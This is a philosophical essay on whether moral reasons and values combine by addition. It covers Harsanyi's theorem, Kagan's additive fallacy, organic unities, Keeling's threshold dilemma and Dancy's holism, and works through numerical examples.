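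### Why the answer has to be a sum

The premises rule out other formulas, such as multiplying the scores instead of adding them. Suppose option A scores 4 on one value and 0 on another, B scores 0 and 4, and C scores 2 and 2. Multiplying gives A and B overall scores of 0 and C a score of 4.

A coin toss between A and B has an average score of 2 on each value, the same as C. By Pareto Indifference, there must then be as much reason for the toss as for C, so the toss must have an overall score of 4. But the averaging rule also applies to overall scores, and it gives the toss ½ × 0 + ½ × 0 = 0. The multiplying rule therefore contradicts the premises.

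Addition gives A, B, C and the toss a total of 4 each, so there is no contradiction. Any formula that preserves averages in this way must multiply each score by a constant and add the results. It may also add a further constant, which doesn't affect the ranking. Pareto Preference ensures that the multipliers are positive.

### Harsanyi's theorem and the objections to it

The mathematics comes from a theorem about societies that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. He assumed that each person's preferences among uncertain prospects, and society's, satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, and that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every member is. These assumptions imply that society's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Wedgwood replaces the people with values and society's preferences with the overall amount of reason. He refers readers to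 Broome's *Weighing Goods* for the details of the proof.

The analogy is imperfect because people can tell us which gamble they prefer, whereas someone has to judge how strongly fairness favours each one. Harsanyi could also argue that people should get equal weights because they deserve equal treatment, but no similar argument supports giving thrift the same weight as fidelity.

Harsanyi took his theorem to support utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total well-being. Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that the theorem doesn't show this, because its utilities are numbers that represent people's preferences among gambles and need not measure well-being. Suppose that each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. One policy gives Ann and Bob 50 units of well-being each, while another gives Ann 100 and Bob 4. The second produces more well-being, 104 units rather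 than 100, but its total utility is 10 + 2 = 12, compared with about 7.07 + 7.07 = 14.14 for the first. A society that maximises total utility would choose the first policy, even though it produces less well-being.

Wedgwood avoids part of this problem because he doesn't infer how much of a value an option has from anyone's preferences among gambles. In his example, one option gives you 100 units of well-being for certain, and another gives you an even chance of 200 or 0. Both have an expected well-being of 100, but he thinks a cautious person can reasonably have more reason to take the certain 100. He therefore distinguishes the amount of well-being from how strongly well-being favours an option, and allows the strength to grow more slowly than the amount. If the strength is the square root of the amount, the certain option has a strength of 10 and the gamble has ½ × √200, or about 7.1.

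The total in the theorem is a sum of these strengths, not of amounts of value. On this view, a reason's contribution to the total already includes an attitude to risk, so two reasonable people with different attitudes to risk could start from the same facts and get different totals.

The objection applies to the total as well. Suppose two values favour an option with weighted strengths of 3 and 2, which add up to 5. We could instead represent them as 2³ = 8 and 2² = 4 and multiply them to get 32, which is 2⁵. Doing this for every option would leave the ranking the same. We can call 5 rather than 32 the real amount of reason only if we insist that the overall measure must follow the averaging rule.

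Broome's reply to the original objection would also help here. He argues, roughly, that our ordinary notion of an amount of good isn't precise, and that how we weigh goods under uncertainty is a sensible way to make it precise. That seems reasonable, but it means the theorem gives us a scale on which reasons add, rather than proving that amounts we already understood add up. The difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants to rank actions, but it does to someone who thinks a score of 50 means twice as much reason as a score of 25.

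Pareto Indifference is also more demanding than it looks. Suppose Ana can choose between two tosses of a fair coin. The first decides between an act that is both kind and honest and an act that is neither. The second decides between an act that is kind but dishonest and one that is honest but unkind. Each toss gives her a 50% chance of acting kindly and a 50% chance of acting honestly. If kindness and honesty are the only values at stake, Pareto Indifference implies that she has equally strong reason to choose either toss, whatever her attitude to risk. But someone who thinks that kindness counts for less when it involves a lie would prefer the first.

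Wedgwood could reply that the lie makes the act less kind, so the two tosses don't have the same chances of full kindness. His theory lets all the facts of a situation affect how good an act is in each respect. This reply works only if we can say how kind the act is without first deciding how much reason there is to do it.

Peter Diamond's 1967 objection to Harsanyi challenges the averaging rule for the overall score. If two patients need the same kidney and giving it to either would be equally good, tossing a coin seems better than just picking one, but averaging gives both methods the same score. Wedgwood could give the toss a higher score by adding fairness to the list of values. The axioms also require every pair of prospects to be comparable, but some philosophers deny that they are when the goods at stake are very different.

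### Where do the weights come from?

The theorem establishes that there are weights but doesn't specify them. In Wedgwood's theory, every value has its own scale, and no common scale covers them all. The weights convert one scale into another, so they can't come from the values themselves. He thinks they come from the agent's practical reason, meaning their reasonable judgement of how much each value matters to what the agent ought to do.

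He leaves open whether the facts of the situation fix a single correct set of weights or only rule out some sets and leave a range of permissible ones. In the restaurant example, let w be the number of points of economy that one point of food quality is worth. The total is 6 against Luna and w against Sole. If reasonable values of w run from 2 to 5, every reasonable diner ought to go to Sole. If they run from 4 to 8, some reasonable diners ought to go to Sole and others to Luna.

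Wedgwood suggests that people may reasonably differ in how they weigh moral values against self-interest. Saintly people may be an example, since they give moral values unusually great weight, while others who give self-interest more weight may be equally reasonable. Some people may be unable to assign definite weights at all. If Wedgwood is right that a range of weights is reasonable, an action has a range of scores, and anyone who publishes a single score has chosen one set of weights for everyone else.

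Tucker suggests inferring the weights of reasons from verdicts about actions, because we are often surer that an action is permissible than we are about how much the reasons for it weigh. If you must choose between enjoying a cookie and saving five lives, you are required to save the lives, so the reason to save them must outweigh the reason to enjoy the cookie. In many situations, we are also allowed to sacrifice a lot to save five people, which suggests that the reason to save them generally has a great deal of weight.

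Each verdict narrows the possible weights a little. If neither the film nor the restaurant is worth a $25 toll but the two together are, then each weighs less than 25 and their sum is more than 25. Weights of 20 and 15 fit these verdicts, but so do 13 and 13, or 24 and 2. Verdicts about other tolls would narrow the weights further. Suppose the film alone is worth a toll of up to $20 and the restaurant alone is worth up to $15. If the weights are fixed and they add, both together should be worth up to $35.

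But if the film and the restaurant together turn out to be worth only $30, one could conclude that the weights don't add. One could also keep addition by saying that each reason weighs less when the other is present, perhaps 17 for the film and 13 for the restaurant. Tucker uses this second strategy for some apparent counterexamples.

Dalia Drai had anticipated this move in her 2018 paper *Reasons Have no Weight*. As Tucker presents her argument, someone who lets weights vary with circumstances has no principled way to assign them, because some set of weights and adjustments will fit any verdict. The mathematics partly supports this charge. Ten facts can occur in 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 combinations, not counting the one in which none is present. Ten fixed weights can fit only some patterns of verdicts about those combinations, but weights that can change freely from one combination to another can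 fit every pattern, so no verdict could count against addition.

Tucker replies that the weights can't change freely. If a circumstance strengthens a reason in one case, it has to do so in a wide range of others, so an adjustment invented to defend addition in one case will probably have implausible results elsewhere. This is a good reply as long as people state the adjustments in advance and keep them few. He admits that in practice we may overlook something that strengthens the reason to save five people in all the cases we consider, and so overestimate how much that reason weighs in general.

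Drai has two further objections, both about default weight. This is the weight a fact has apart from any particular circumstances. The first objection is that if we learn default weights from verdicts, they can't explain how we recognise that an action is right. Tucker accepts this and compares default weights to electrons. We can see a table without knowing anything about the particles that make it up, and scientists learn about electrons from their role in explaining what we can observe. The second objection is that we can compare two default weights only by putting both reasons in the same situation, so we learn only what they weigh in that situation. Tucker denies that this is the only way. It seems clear, for instance, that a lot of pleasure over the next five minutes has more default weight than a little.

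Physicists believe in electrons partly because the theory predicts new observations. We could test the weights similarly, by working them out from some verdicts and checking whether they predict others, just as Dawes tested his best-fitting weights on new students. If they did, we would have some reason to trust them in cases where people have no firm opinion. But the evidence would still consist of people's verdicts. If two groups disagree about how much someone may sacrifice for a stranger, the method will produce different weights for each group and won't show which group is right.

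## Which cases does addition get wrong?

Testing weights against verdicts can turn up cases that no fixed weights fit. Some facts seem to matter a great deal in one case and not at all in another, but if weights add, a fact that weighs 20 changes the total by 20 whatever else is true.

The best-known examples come from the debate over killing and letting die. In 1975, James Rachels described two men who each want a young cousin dead. Smith drowns his cousin in the bath. Jones goes in to do the same, finds his cousin already unconscious under the water, and lets him die. Rachels thought Smith behaved no worse than Jones. He concluded that killing is no worse in itself than letting die, and that other factors must explain why most killings are worse.

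Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, objected to the method of changing one factor, keeping the others the same, and seeing whether the verdict changes. He argued that this method takes for granted how moral factors combine. Kagan (1992), in *The Structure of Normative Ethics*, gives the example of stealing a boat to reach someone who is drowning. The rescue counts in favour of the act, the owner's rights count against it, and if the person drowning is your wife, that may count too. Some function determines the act's moral status from these factors, and addition is only one candidate.

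Write the status of an act as f(x, y), where x is either killing or letting die and y is everything else about the case. Rachels judges that f(killing, bath) = f(letting die, bath), and infers that killing makes no difference in any other case either. This follows if f is a sum, g(x) + h(y), because the difference between the two acts is then

[g(killing) + h(y)] − [g(letting die) + h(y)] = g(killing) − g(letting die)

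and y has dropped out. For many other functions it doesn't follow.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* reports two of Kagan's objections to assuming that reasons add up. He asks why the function should be addition rather than, say, multiplication. He also argues that somebody could describe a different matched pair in which killing seems far worse than letting die, and comparing matched pairs would then prove both that killing is worse in itself and that it isn't. Hill, in *Error Theories and Bare-Difference Methodology*, defends cases of this kind. In one, a man finds his cousin drowning and kills him when he could simply let him die, which Hill thinks is worse than what either Smith or Jones did. Hill says that at least one of the conflicting intuitions must be mistaken. On Kagan's view, both could be right, since killing may make a difference in one setting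 and none in another.

The bath cases are weak evidence against addition, though, because what Smith and Jones do may not be morally equivalent. Frances Kamm thinks that if killing the culprit would bring the boy back to life, it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones. Warren Quinn allows that the two acts may be equally bad but thinks that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. He compares break-ins by the police with break-ins by ordinary citizens. The police need less justification to enter your home without permission, but when they have none, their break-in is at least as bad. If Quinn is right, the bath cases show how bad two unjustified acts are, whereas a tally of reasons is supposed to determine whether an act is justified.

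Kagan's example of self-defence avoids this difficulty, because it concerns what people may do. Suppose a man is trying to murder you beside a deep pit. You may push him in, and if he is about to fall in by himself, you may keep quiet. Pushing him seems no worse than keeping quiet. If he were an innocent passer-by, pushing him would be much worse than keeping quiet.

A multiplicative rule fits these judgements. For example, a death could have a badness of 100, which is multiplied by 3 for killing or by 1 for letting die, then by 1 if the victim is innocent or by 0 if he is attacking you.

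| | Innocent passer-by | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Kill | 100 × 3 × 1 = 300 | 100 × 3 × 0 = 0 |
| Let die | 100 × 1 × 1 = 100 | 100 × 1 × 0 = 0 |
| Difference | 200 | 0 |

Addition can't produce this table, because it would make the difference between the rows the same in both columns. Suppose we count self-defence as a separate reason with a weight of 300. Killing the attacker then has a badness of 300 − 300 = 0, as it should, but letting him die has one of 100 − 300 = −200. The tally therefore implies that you have much more reason to let him die than to kill him.

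### When logarithms help

If the multiplier for an attacker were 0.1 instead of 0, the scores would be 300 and 100 for the passer-by, and 30 and 10 for the attacker. The differences are 200 and 20, so these scores don't add either. But the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and the logarithms (to base 10) do add:

| | Innocent passer-by | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Kill | 2.48 | 1.48 |
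| Let die | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Difference | 0.48 | 0.48 |

As with Wedgwood's total, changing the scale turns multiplication into addition without changing the ranking. Schwarz's *Is value additive?* makes the same point in defence of addition.

Taking logarithms cannot turn multiplication into addition when a multiplier is zero, because zero has no logarithm. No other change of scale would help. Killing is worse than letting die in one column and exactly as bad in the other, and any rescaling that preserves the order also preserves ties. Addition requires the extra badness of killing to be the same in both columns, but it would have to be positive in one and zero in the other.

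Someone could reply that killing an attacker is very slightly worse than letting him die. Logarithms would then work, and people's intuitions probably couldn't distinguish a multiplier of 0 from one of 0.001. But adding logarithms also gives the wrong total when one act does two separate harms. If their badness is 300 and 100, the total should be 400, but the logarithms add up to 4.48, the logarithm of 30,000. We would have to multiply the factors that affect each harm and then add up the harms. The last step is still a sum, but each harm's weight depends on the circumstances, as in the adjusted sum.

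### Organic unities

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore warned against assuming that values add. He held that some wholes, which he called organic unities, are worth more or less than the sum of their parts. One of his examples was the awareness of a beautiful object, which he thought much more valuable than the object and the awareness would be separately. *The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown 2020) gives more everyday cases, such as a team of mediocre players who work well together and beat a team of brilliant individualists.

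Brown's main example comes from Kant, who is supposed to have thought that happiness is good in a virtuous person and bad in a vicious one. Brown gives the four possibilities these illustrative values:

| | Happy | Unhappy |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 6 | 4 |
| Vicious | 0 | 2 |

Happiness adds 2 in the top row and takes away 2 in the bottom row, so it has no fixed value to add to that of virtue. Addition gives the right totals if we instead describe the same people by whether they are virtuous and whether they get what they deserve. If virtue is worth 4 and getting what one deserves is worth 2, the happy virtuous person scores 4 + 2 = 6, the unhappy virtuous person 4, the unhappy vicious person 2 and the happy vicious person 0. Brown credits this redescription to Graham Oddie.

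Schwarz recommends looking for such a description whenever addition seems to fail. He likes cycling and he likes listening to music, but not both at once. He concludes that he also cares about being able to focus on what he is doing.

The strategy doesn't always produce familiar values. Suppose that virtue and happiness are valuable only together, so that a happy virtuous person scores 1 and the other three combinations score 0. Oddie showed that no two independent features can give these scores. If virtue and happiness had separate values, happiness would have to add the same amount to everyone's score, but here it adds 1 for a virtuous person and nothing for someone without virtue. Replacing either feature with desert leads to the same contradiction. We could still make "virtuous and happy" a single value worth 1, which Schwarz allows as a last resort. He regards addition as a rule for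 describing our values, so he doesn't think examples could refute it.

The rule still has some content. It requires what Schwarz calls separability, which means that replacing one component with another always moves the total in the same direction. It is well known that separability leads to addition only under further technical conditions, and a small example shows why. Suppose someone ranks nine acts by how kind and how honest they are, with 9 the best:

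| | Low honesty | Medium honesty | High honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low kindness | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Medium kindness | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| High kindness | 5 | 7 | 9 |

In this ranking, higher numbers are better, and more kindness or more honesty always raises an act's rank. But no scores for low, medium and high kindness (k₁, k₂, k₃) and honesty (h₁, h₂, h₃) add up to this ranking. The act with low kindness and medium honesty ranks 3, and the act with medium kindness and low honesty ranks 2, so k₁ + h₂ > k₂ + h₁. The act with medium kindness and high honesty ranks 8, and the act with high kindness and medium honesty ranks 7, so k₂ + h₃ > k₃ + h₂. Adding these inequalities and cancelling k₂ and h₂ gives k₁ + h₃ > k₃ + h₁. The act with low kindness and high honesty should therefore rank above the act with high kindness and low honesty, but the first ranks 4 and the second ranks 5.

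One condition that would rule out such rankings is that values have no gaps. If changing one component takes an option from well below another to well above it, some intermediate change should make the two equal. A commenter on Schwarz's post points out that this condition may fail in Kant's case. If the happiness of deserving people always mattered more than that of undeserving people, the possible values could form two separate ranges with nothing in between. Schwarz agrees that the condition can fail but isn't sure how serious the problem is.

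### Brown's way of making any values add

Brown argues that addition, properly defined, puts no limit on the values of complete outcomes. The obvious definition, on which the value of "X and Y" is the value of X plus the value of Y, can't be right because it double counts whatever X and Y share. "X and X" is equivalent to X, so any X would be worth twice as much as itself, which is possible only if its value is zero. Brown treats one proposition as part of another if the other entails it. "She is virtuous" and "she is happy" both entail "she is virtuous or happy", so adding their values counts that part twice.

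To avoid this, he divides each outcome into parts that don't overlap. In Kant's case, these are the denials of the other three outcomes. To know that someone is virtuous and happy is to know that she isn't virtuous and unhappy, isn't vicious and unhappy, and isn't vicious and happy. There are four denials and four outcomes, so we can solve four equations for the four unknown values:

| Denial | Value |
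|---|---|
| Not (virtuous and happy) | −2 |
| Not (virtuous and unhappy) | 0 |
| Not (vicious and unhappy) | 2 |
| Not (vicious and happy) | 4 |

The happy virtuous person then scores 0 + 2 + 4 = 6, and the happy vicious person scores −2 + 0 + 2 = 0, as before. The same method works for any values we assign to the outcomes, including the "only together" values that Oddie's approach could not handle.

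Brown concludes that the claim that values add up is substantive only for things whose parts can exist by themselves. Someone could cut a painting in two and hang the halves separately. If the painting is good because its halves contrast, neither half has that merit alone, so the values of the halves needn't add up to the value of the whole. But nobody can be virtuous or happy without being so in some specific way, and Brown thinks only the value of the specific outcome matters in practice.

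This is little help to anyone who wants to score actions, because we can find the values of the denials only if we already know the values of the outcomes, but a tally is meant to work out the value of an action we haven't yet judged. Brown accepts that parts valued in this way don't explain the value of the whole. A useful tally needs considerations that people can recognise and weigh beforehand, and the following cases put these in doubt.

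### Heat and rain

Nair discusses a case from the philosopher John Horty in which you are thinking of going for a run. Heat would be a reason not to, and so would rain. But on a hot day the rain would cool you down, so together they may be a weaker reason not to run than either is alone. Suppose heat alone has a weight of 8, rain alone 7, and both together 3. Adding the separate weights gives 15, which is too high.

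The usual reply is that heat and rain are derivative reasons. They count against running only because they would make the run unpleasant, and this unpleasantness is the fundamental reason. Its weight is 8 in the heat, 7 in the rain and 3 in both. Each case has only one fundamental reason against running, so there is nothing to add. Nair accepts the general strategy, but notes that people disagree about which reasons are fundamental here. Perhaps the rain is primarily a reason not to be out in the rain.

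Nair gives a similar case about belief, in which John and Bill dislike each other and you wonder whether exactly one of them will come to a party. Suppose each has a 10% chance of coming, and the chance that both will come is 0.5%. The chance that exactly one comes is then 9.5% + 9.5% = 19%. Learning only that John is coming raises it to 95%, as does learning only that Bill is coming. Learning that both are coming reduces it to zero. Nair replies that John's coming is more fundamentally a reason to believe that John will come without Bill, and Bill's coming is a reason to believe that Bill will come without John. Each supports "exactly one will come" by supporting a different way for it to be true, and the two ways exclude each other.

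Nair himself points out a problem with this reply. The film and the restaurant are also derivative reasons to cross the toll bridge, and they are fundamental reasons for different acts. So if only fundamental reasons for the same act add, addition no longer explains the case that made it attractive. Nair is fairly optimistic that we can let some reasons for different acts combine. Tucker's requirement that options be fully specific may help, since both reasons support the option of crossing, watching the film and then eating. But we still have to find the right description of the options before we can add.

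### Exactly one of two

Keeling gives a more dramatic example of the same pattern. A bomb will destroy all life on Earth if two guarded switches, one in London and one in Chicago, are in opposite positions. Both are now up. Two villains, unaware of each other, each plan to flip one of the switches at midnight. We ought to panic if exactly one villain gets past the guards, but if both do, the switches will match again and the bomb won't go off.

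No weights can represent this. Let the score be c when neither villain gets through, and let the villains add w₁ and w₂. The four scores are:

- neither: c
- London only: c + w₁
- Chicago only: c + w₂
- both: c + w₁ + w₂

The scores for "neither" and "both" add up to 2c + w₁ + w₂, and so do the scores for "London only" and "Chicago only". If we ought to panic in exactly the last two cases, both of their scores must be above some threshold, and the other two scores must not be. But then the last two scores would have a larger total, which contradicts the totals being equal. Keeling proves this for a threshold of zero, but the argument works for any threshold. It also shows that addition can't produce the opposite pattern, in which you ought to run if it is both hot and raining or neither, but not if it is only one.

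Keeling doesn't think these cases refute addition. One can say that the reason to panic is that the bomb will go off, and that the villains' progress matters only because of that. So he looks for a problem with addition in cases where reasons appear to combine normally.

### Keeling's dilemma

In some cases, two considerations are enough together but not separately. For example, you are meeting a secret agent in a pub, and you know only that she will have a grey trench coat and an anti-nuclear badge. You should believe that a woman in the corner is the agent if she has both, but not if she has only one. In other cases, either consideration is enough. If only baked beans and a purple scarf are left on your shopping list, you ought to go into a shop that sells either.

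Keeling also gives moral examples. A witness ought to confirm having seen a defendant plotting against the state only if doing so would be both honest and just, and it might be unjust if the state is illegitimate. But suppose you promised your grandmother that you would give money to homeless people, and giving some to the person in front of you would also be kind. Either the promise or the kindness is enough reason to give.

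Recall that Keeling codes each factor as +1 if it holds and −1 if it doesn't. With two factors that each have a weight of 1, the totals are:

| Which factors hold | Total | Strict threshold (above 0) | Weak threshold (0 or above) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 + 1 = 2 | yes | yes |
| First only | 1 − 1 = 0 | no | yes |
| Second only | −1 + 1 = 0 | no | yes |
| Neither | −1 − 1 = −2 | no | no |

The strict threshold gives the right answers when both factors are needed, and the weak threshold gives the right answers when either is enough. No choice of weights lets one threshold handle both kinds of case. When only the first factor holds, the total is w₁ − w₂, and when only the second holds, it is w₂ − w₁, the same number with the opposite sign. These totals can't both be above zero, as the strict threshold would require when either factor is enough, or both be below zero, as the weak threshold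 would require when both are needed.

A defender of addition could deny that one of the two kinds of case exists. Keeling thinks either denial would weaken the case for addition. If there are no cases in which either reason is enough, something must stop two sufficient reasons from occurring together. The obvious explanation is that one reason switches the other off, but the additive model assumes that reasons don't interfere in this way. If there are no cases in which both reasons are needed, we can drop addition and say that an act is right when there is a sufficient reason for it.

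### Four repairs

Keeling considers four ways to rescue the model. The most direct is to use the strict threshold when both factors are needed and the weak one when either is enough. But then the weights alone no longer determine what one ought to do, because they are the same in both kinds of case. Something else must determine which threshold applies, and it can't be the fact that both factors are needed, since that is what the threshold was supposed to explain.

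Keeling objects to ranking the factors and letting the higher-ranked one break ties, because the same factors can combine in different patterns. For example, a court may ask whether you saw both of two defendants enter a bank, or whether you saw at least one of them. Both questions depend on whether you saw each defendant, but you can honestly answer "yes" to the first only if you saw both, and to the second if you saw either. Keeling also objects to leaving ties to judgement. If a principle guides the judgement, Keeling argues, we should state that principle instead of appealing to judgement, and if no principle does, what we ought to do is arbitrary.

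Another repair adds a constant, called a bias, to every total. With the weights above, a bias of −1 changes the four totals to 1, −1, −1 and −3, so both factors are needed for a positive total. A bias of +1 changes them to 3, 1, 1 and −1, so either factor is enough. No single bias produces both results, which raises the same question about what selects it. Keeling adds that a bias is in effect an extra reason, since it counts for or against every act but doesn't correspond to anything people consider when they deliberate.

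Making the weights imprecise doesn't help either. Suppose each of the two factors weighs somewhere between 0.5 and 1. If only one holds, the total could be anything from 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 to 1 − 0.5 = +0.5. A cautious rule requires the total to be positive for every possible pair of weights, so both factors must hold. A permissive rule requires a positive total for only one possible pair, so one factor is enough. Keeling proves that neither rule handles both kinds of case.

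The last repair is to give a missing factor a value of 0 instead of −1. This makes sense in the grandmother case, because having made no promise is hardly a reason against giving. If the promise and the kindness weigh 10 each, the total is 20 with both, 10 with either and 0 with neither, so the strict threshold now fits "either is enough". But it can't fit "both are needed", because that requires that neither w₁ nor w₂ be above zero on its own, and then their sum can't be above zero either. The weak threshold fits neither kind of case, since the act passes it even when both factors are missing and the total is 0.

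### Can we move the threshold?

With factors coded as 0 and 1 and weights of 1, there is a simple way to get all the verdicts right, which is to use a threshold of 0.5 in some cases and 1.5 in others:

| Factors that hold | Total | Above 0.5? | Above 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | yes | yes |
| One | 1 | yes | no |
| Neither | 0 | no | no |

Moving the threshold is the same as adding a bias, so Keeling's objections to a bias apply. We need a reason to set the threshold at 0.5 for the shop and 1.5 for the agent, other than that these numbers give the right verdicts.

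In many cases, a better answer is that the threshold is the weight of the reasons against the action. If the toll to cross a bridge is $25, you need both the film (20) and the restaurant (15) to justify crossing, but if it is $12, either is enough. The threshold falls from 25 to 12 because the toll is a reason against crossing. Similarly, going into a shop takes time, which might weigh 0.5 against going in. Another of Keeling's examples is a plant that you ought to buy only if it both flowers in summer and needs little watering. Its price might weigh 1.5 against buying it.

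Keeling has partly anticipated this. He says his theorem covers only cases in which any other considerations are exactly balanced, and he sees no obvious reason to think they are unbalanced in his examples. But time and money are obvious reasons against shopping, and without a reason of that kind, it is hard to see why a plant with one attractive feature wouldn't be worth having.

For beliefs, the threshold can come from how likely something was to begin with. Suppose you should believe a claim when the odds in its favour are better than 2 to 1. If the odds that the woman in the pub is the agent start at 1 to 20, and the coat and the badge each multiply them by 8, either alone gives 8/20 = 0.4 and both give 64/20 = 3.2, so you need both. In an example from Keeling, you would be justified in believing that your teenage son has smoked marijuana if he either smells of it or is visibly high.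 If those odds start at 1 to 4 and each sign multiplies them by 12, one sign raises them to 3, which is enough. On a logarithmic scale, both calculations are sums, but they start from different constants. The starting constant is a bias, but people do consider it when they ask how likely something was in the first place.

In Keeling's hardest cases, honesty and justice seem to follow different patterns. The witness's testimony must be both honest and just to be justified. In the other case, an examiner has accidentally swapped your low grade with your friend's high one, and you are the only student who knows. Telling your friend would be honest and just, and Keeling says either would be enough to justify it. But the factors may not be the same in the two cases. Unjust testimony helps an illegitimate state punish someone, which is a weighty reason against giving it. When we imagine honesty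 alone justifying telling your friend, we naturally assume that justice is neutral, not that telling would be unjust. With weights of 1, the unjust but honest testimony scores 1 − 1 = 0 and the honest disclosure scores 1 + 0 = 1, so a strict threshold of zero gives the right verdict in both cases. But a fixed table of weights isn't enough to get this result, because we have to decide what the absence of justice weighs in each situation.

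Even with a movable threshold, addition can't fit every pattern of verdicts. Two factors, each present or absent, allow 16 patterns of yes and no, and weights with a suitable threshold can represent 14 of them. The two exceptions are "yes" only when exactly one factor is present, and "yes" only when both or neither are. Four factors allow 65,536 patterns, of which weights and a threshold can represent only 1,882, or about 3%. So a set of verdicts could still show that a particular list of considerations doesn't combine by addition.

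Moving the threshold also means that nobody can work out the verdict from the total alone. A total of 1 is enough for the shop but not for the plant. If the threshold stands for reasons such as time and money, it would be clearer to add them to the list and return the threshold to zero. If nobody can name a reason for it, whoever sets the threshold is deciding the case.

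## What if circumstances cancel, weaken or reverse a reason?

Moving the threshold changes how much support an action needs. Circumstances can also change how much support, if any, a fact gives an action. Ana's promise is a reason to help Ben move, but it may not be one if Ben got it by threatening to publish her diary.

Atomism is the view that a fact that favours an action in one situation favours it in every situation, with the same weight. Holism denies this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most ethical theory assumed atomism until the end of the twentieth century, but holism may now be the dominant view.

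The best-known holist, Jonathan Dancy, argues from cases. A promise is normally a reason to do what you promised, but perhaps not if someone coerced you into making it. The fact that people enjoy something is normally a reason to help them do it, but if they enjoy humiliating others, Dancy thinks their enjoyment is a reason not to help. Someone's need for help gives you more reason to help if you are the only person around, and less if their trouble is their own fault.

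The holists Garrett Cullity and Ralf Bader both deny that the humiliation case is a genuine example of holism. An atomist can explain the case by saying that the bully's enjoyment still counts in favour of helping the bully, but the victim's suffering outweighs it. Suppose the suffering weighs 50 and the enjoyment weighs 5. The atomist's total is −50 + 5 = −45. Dancy counts the enjoyment against helping, so his total is −50 − 5 = −55. You shouldn't help on either view, so the verdict doesn't show who is right.

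A more informative comparison is between two bullies who would cause the same suffering, only one of whom would enjoy it. Many people would think it worse to help the one who would enjoy it, which favours Dancy. But they may be judging the bully's character rather than the act. In *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013), a seminar handout, Berker expects utilitarians to give this kind of reply to Dancy's similar case of a boy who squishes worms for fun.

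Holists now rely more on cases of partiality. Suppose a man can save either his wife or two strangers, and each life weighs 100. It seems permissible to save his wife, so something must raise the weight on her side to about 200. The marriage could be a further reason with a weight of 100, or it could double the weight of her life without being a reason itself. An atomist can accept only the first explanation. Tucker prefers the second because it fits better with what the man would be thinking. The man would be trying to save one thing, his wife, who matters more to him because of their marriage. If the marriage were a separate reason, he might think that he should save the strangers if only her life were at stake, but that his marriage is at stake too.

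The second explanation also handles smaller harms better. Suppose a stranger's broken arm weighs 10. If the marriage doubles the weight of harms to his wife, her broken arm weighs 20. If the marriage is a separate reason that adds 100 whenever she needs help, her arm weighs 110, which is more than a stranger's life. If that separate reason counts only when her death would end the marriage, her arm weighs 10, and he has no more reason to help her than to help a stranger. An atomist could avoid both results by adding a separate reason for each kind of harm, but each reason would need exactly the weight that doubling predicts.

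### Switches and dimmers

Holists distinguish four ways in which a circumstance can affect a reason without being a reason itself:

| Circumstance | Effect | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Enabler | makes a fact a reason when it normally isn't one | a beaver can feel, so what is good for it gives us reasons |
| Disabler | stops a fact from being a reason when it normally is one | someone extorted the promise |
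| Amplifier | makes a reason weigh more | nobody else can help |
| Attenuator | makes a reason weigh less | the person in need is to blame |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares conditions (enablers and disablers) to an on/off switch and modifiers (amplifiers and attenuators) to a dimmer. Disablers differ from exclusionary reasons, which are reasons not to act on another reason and leave that reason's weight unchanged.

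Tucker defines all four by their effect on a fact's default weight. A promise has some weight by default, so a threat that removes that weight is a disabler. Dancy also describes the same case by calling the absence of a threat an enabler. Both descriptions give the same score.

A circumstance that disables a reason can itself be disabled. If Ben was obviously joking about the diary and Ana knew it, his "threat" doesn't disable the promise, which keeps its weight of 20. So one has to check both whether a known disabler is present and whether anything stops it from working.

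A circumstance can also reverse a reason, which none of the four terms describes. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, Dancy gives the example of a drug that makes red things look blue and blue things look red. The fact that something looks red to you is normally a reason to believe that it is red, but once you have taken the drug, that same fact is a reason to believe that it is blue. Berker's handout calls such circumstances "flippers". We could also say that the drug disables the support for "red" and enables support for "blue".

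### Undercutting and rebutting

A drug can also remove support without reversing it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you seem to see a pink elephant, then discover that someone slipped a hallucinogen into your coffee. What you seem to see is no longer evidence of an elephant. Epistemologists call this discovery an undercutting defeater, their term for a disabler of evidence. A rebutting defeater instead supports the opposite conclusion, as when a friend who drank only water tells you there is no elephant. The philosopher John Pollock introduced this distinction.

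Your friend's report would be evidence against there being an elephant even if you hadn't seen anything yourself. The news about the coffee wouldn't, because it matters only by making other evidence unreliable. In Ana's case, the injured wrist rebuts the promise because it supports a different action. In Ben's case, the threat undercuts the promise. The threat is not a reason to drive anyone to hospital, since even with the threat there would be no reason to go if the stranger weren't hurt.

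### Adjust first, then add

Dancy thinks holism rules out what he calls the kitchen scale model, on which each consideration keeps its weight whatever we combine it with. Tucker replies that we can use a scale if we adjust the reasons' weights first. In his procedure, we start with each fact's default weight, apply any enablers and disablers, and then apply any amplifiers and attenuators. This gives the weights wᵢ(c) in the adjusted sum. We then add up the adjusted weights on each side and compare the totals.

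Suppose that Ben extorted Ana's promise and that nobody else is around to help the stranger, which raises the weight of his treatment from 60 to 75:

| Fact | Default weight | After conditions | After modifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stranger gets treatment sooner | +60 | +60 | +75 |
| Ana promised to help Ben | −20 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben carries the boxes alone | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| The trip uses fuel | −5 | −5 | −5 |
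| Total | +25 | +45 | +60 |

The threat alone raises the score from +25 to +45, and the empty road raises it to +60. The order of the steps matters when a modifier adds a fixed amount. If Ana's promise had been especially solemn, someone might add 10 to its weight. Adding the 10 after the threat has reduced the weight to 0 would give an extorted promise a weight of 10. In Tucker's scheme, an amplifier can strengthen only something that is already a reason.

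Someone could leave the promise at 20 and add "Ben extorted the promise" as another argument for the lift. With the stranger's treatment back at 60, the total is 60 + 5 − 35 = +30 if this argument weighs 5, and +55 if it weighs 30. Only a weight of 20 gives +45. If the promise had weighed 50, the new argument would have to weigh 50 too.

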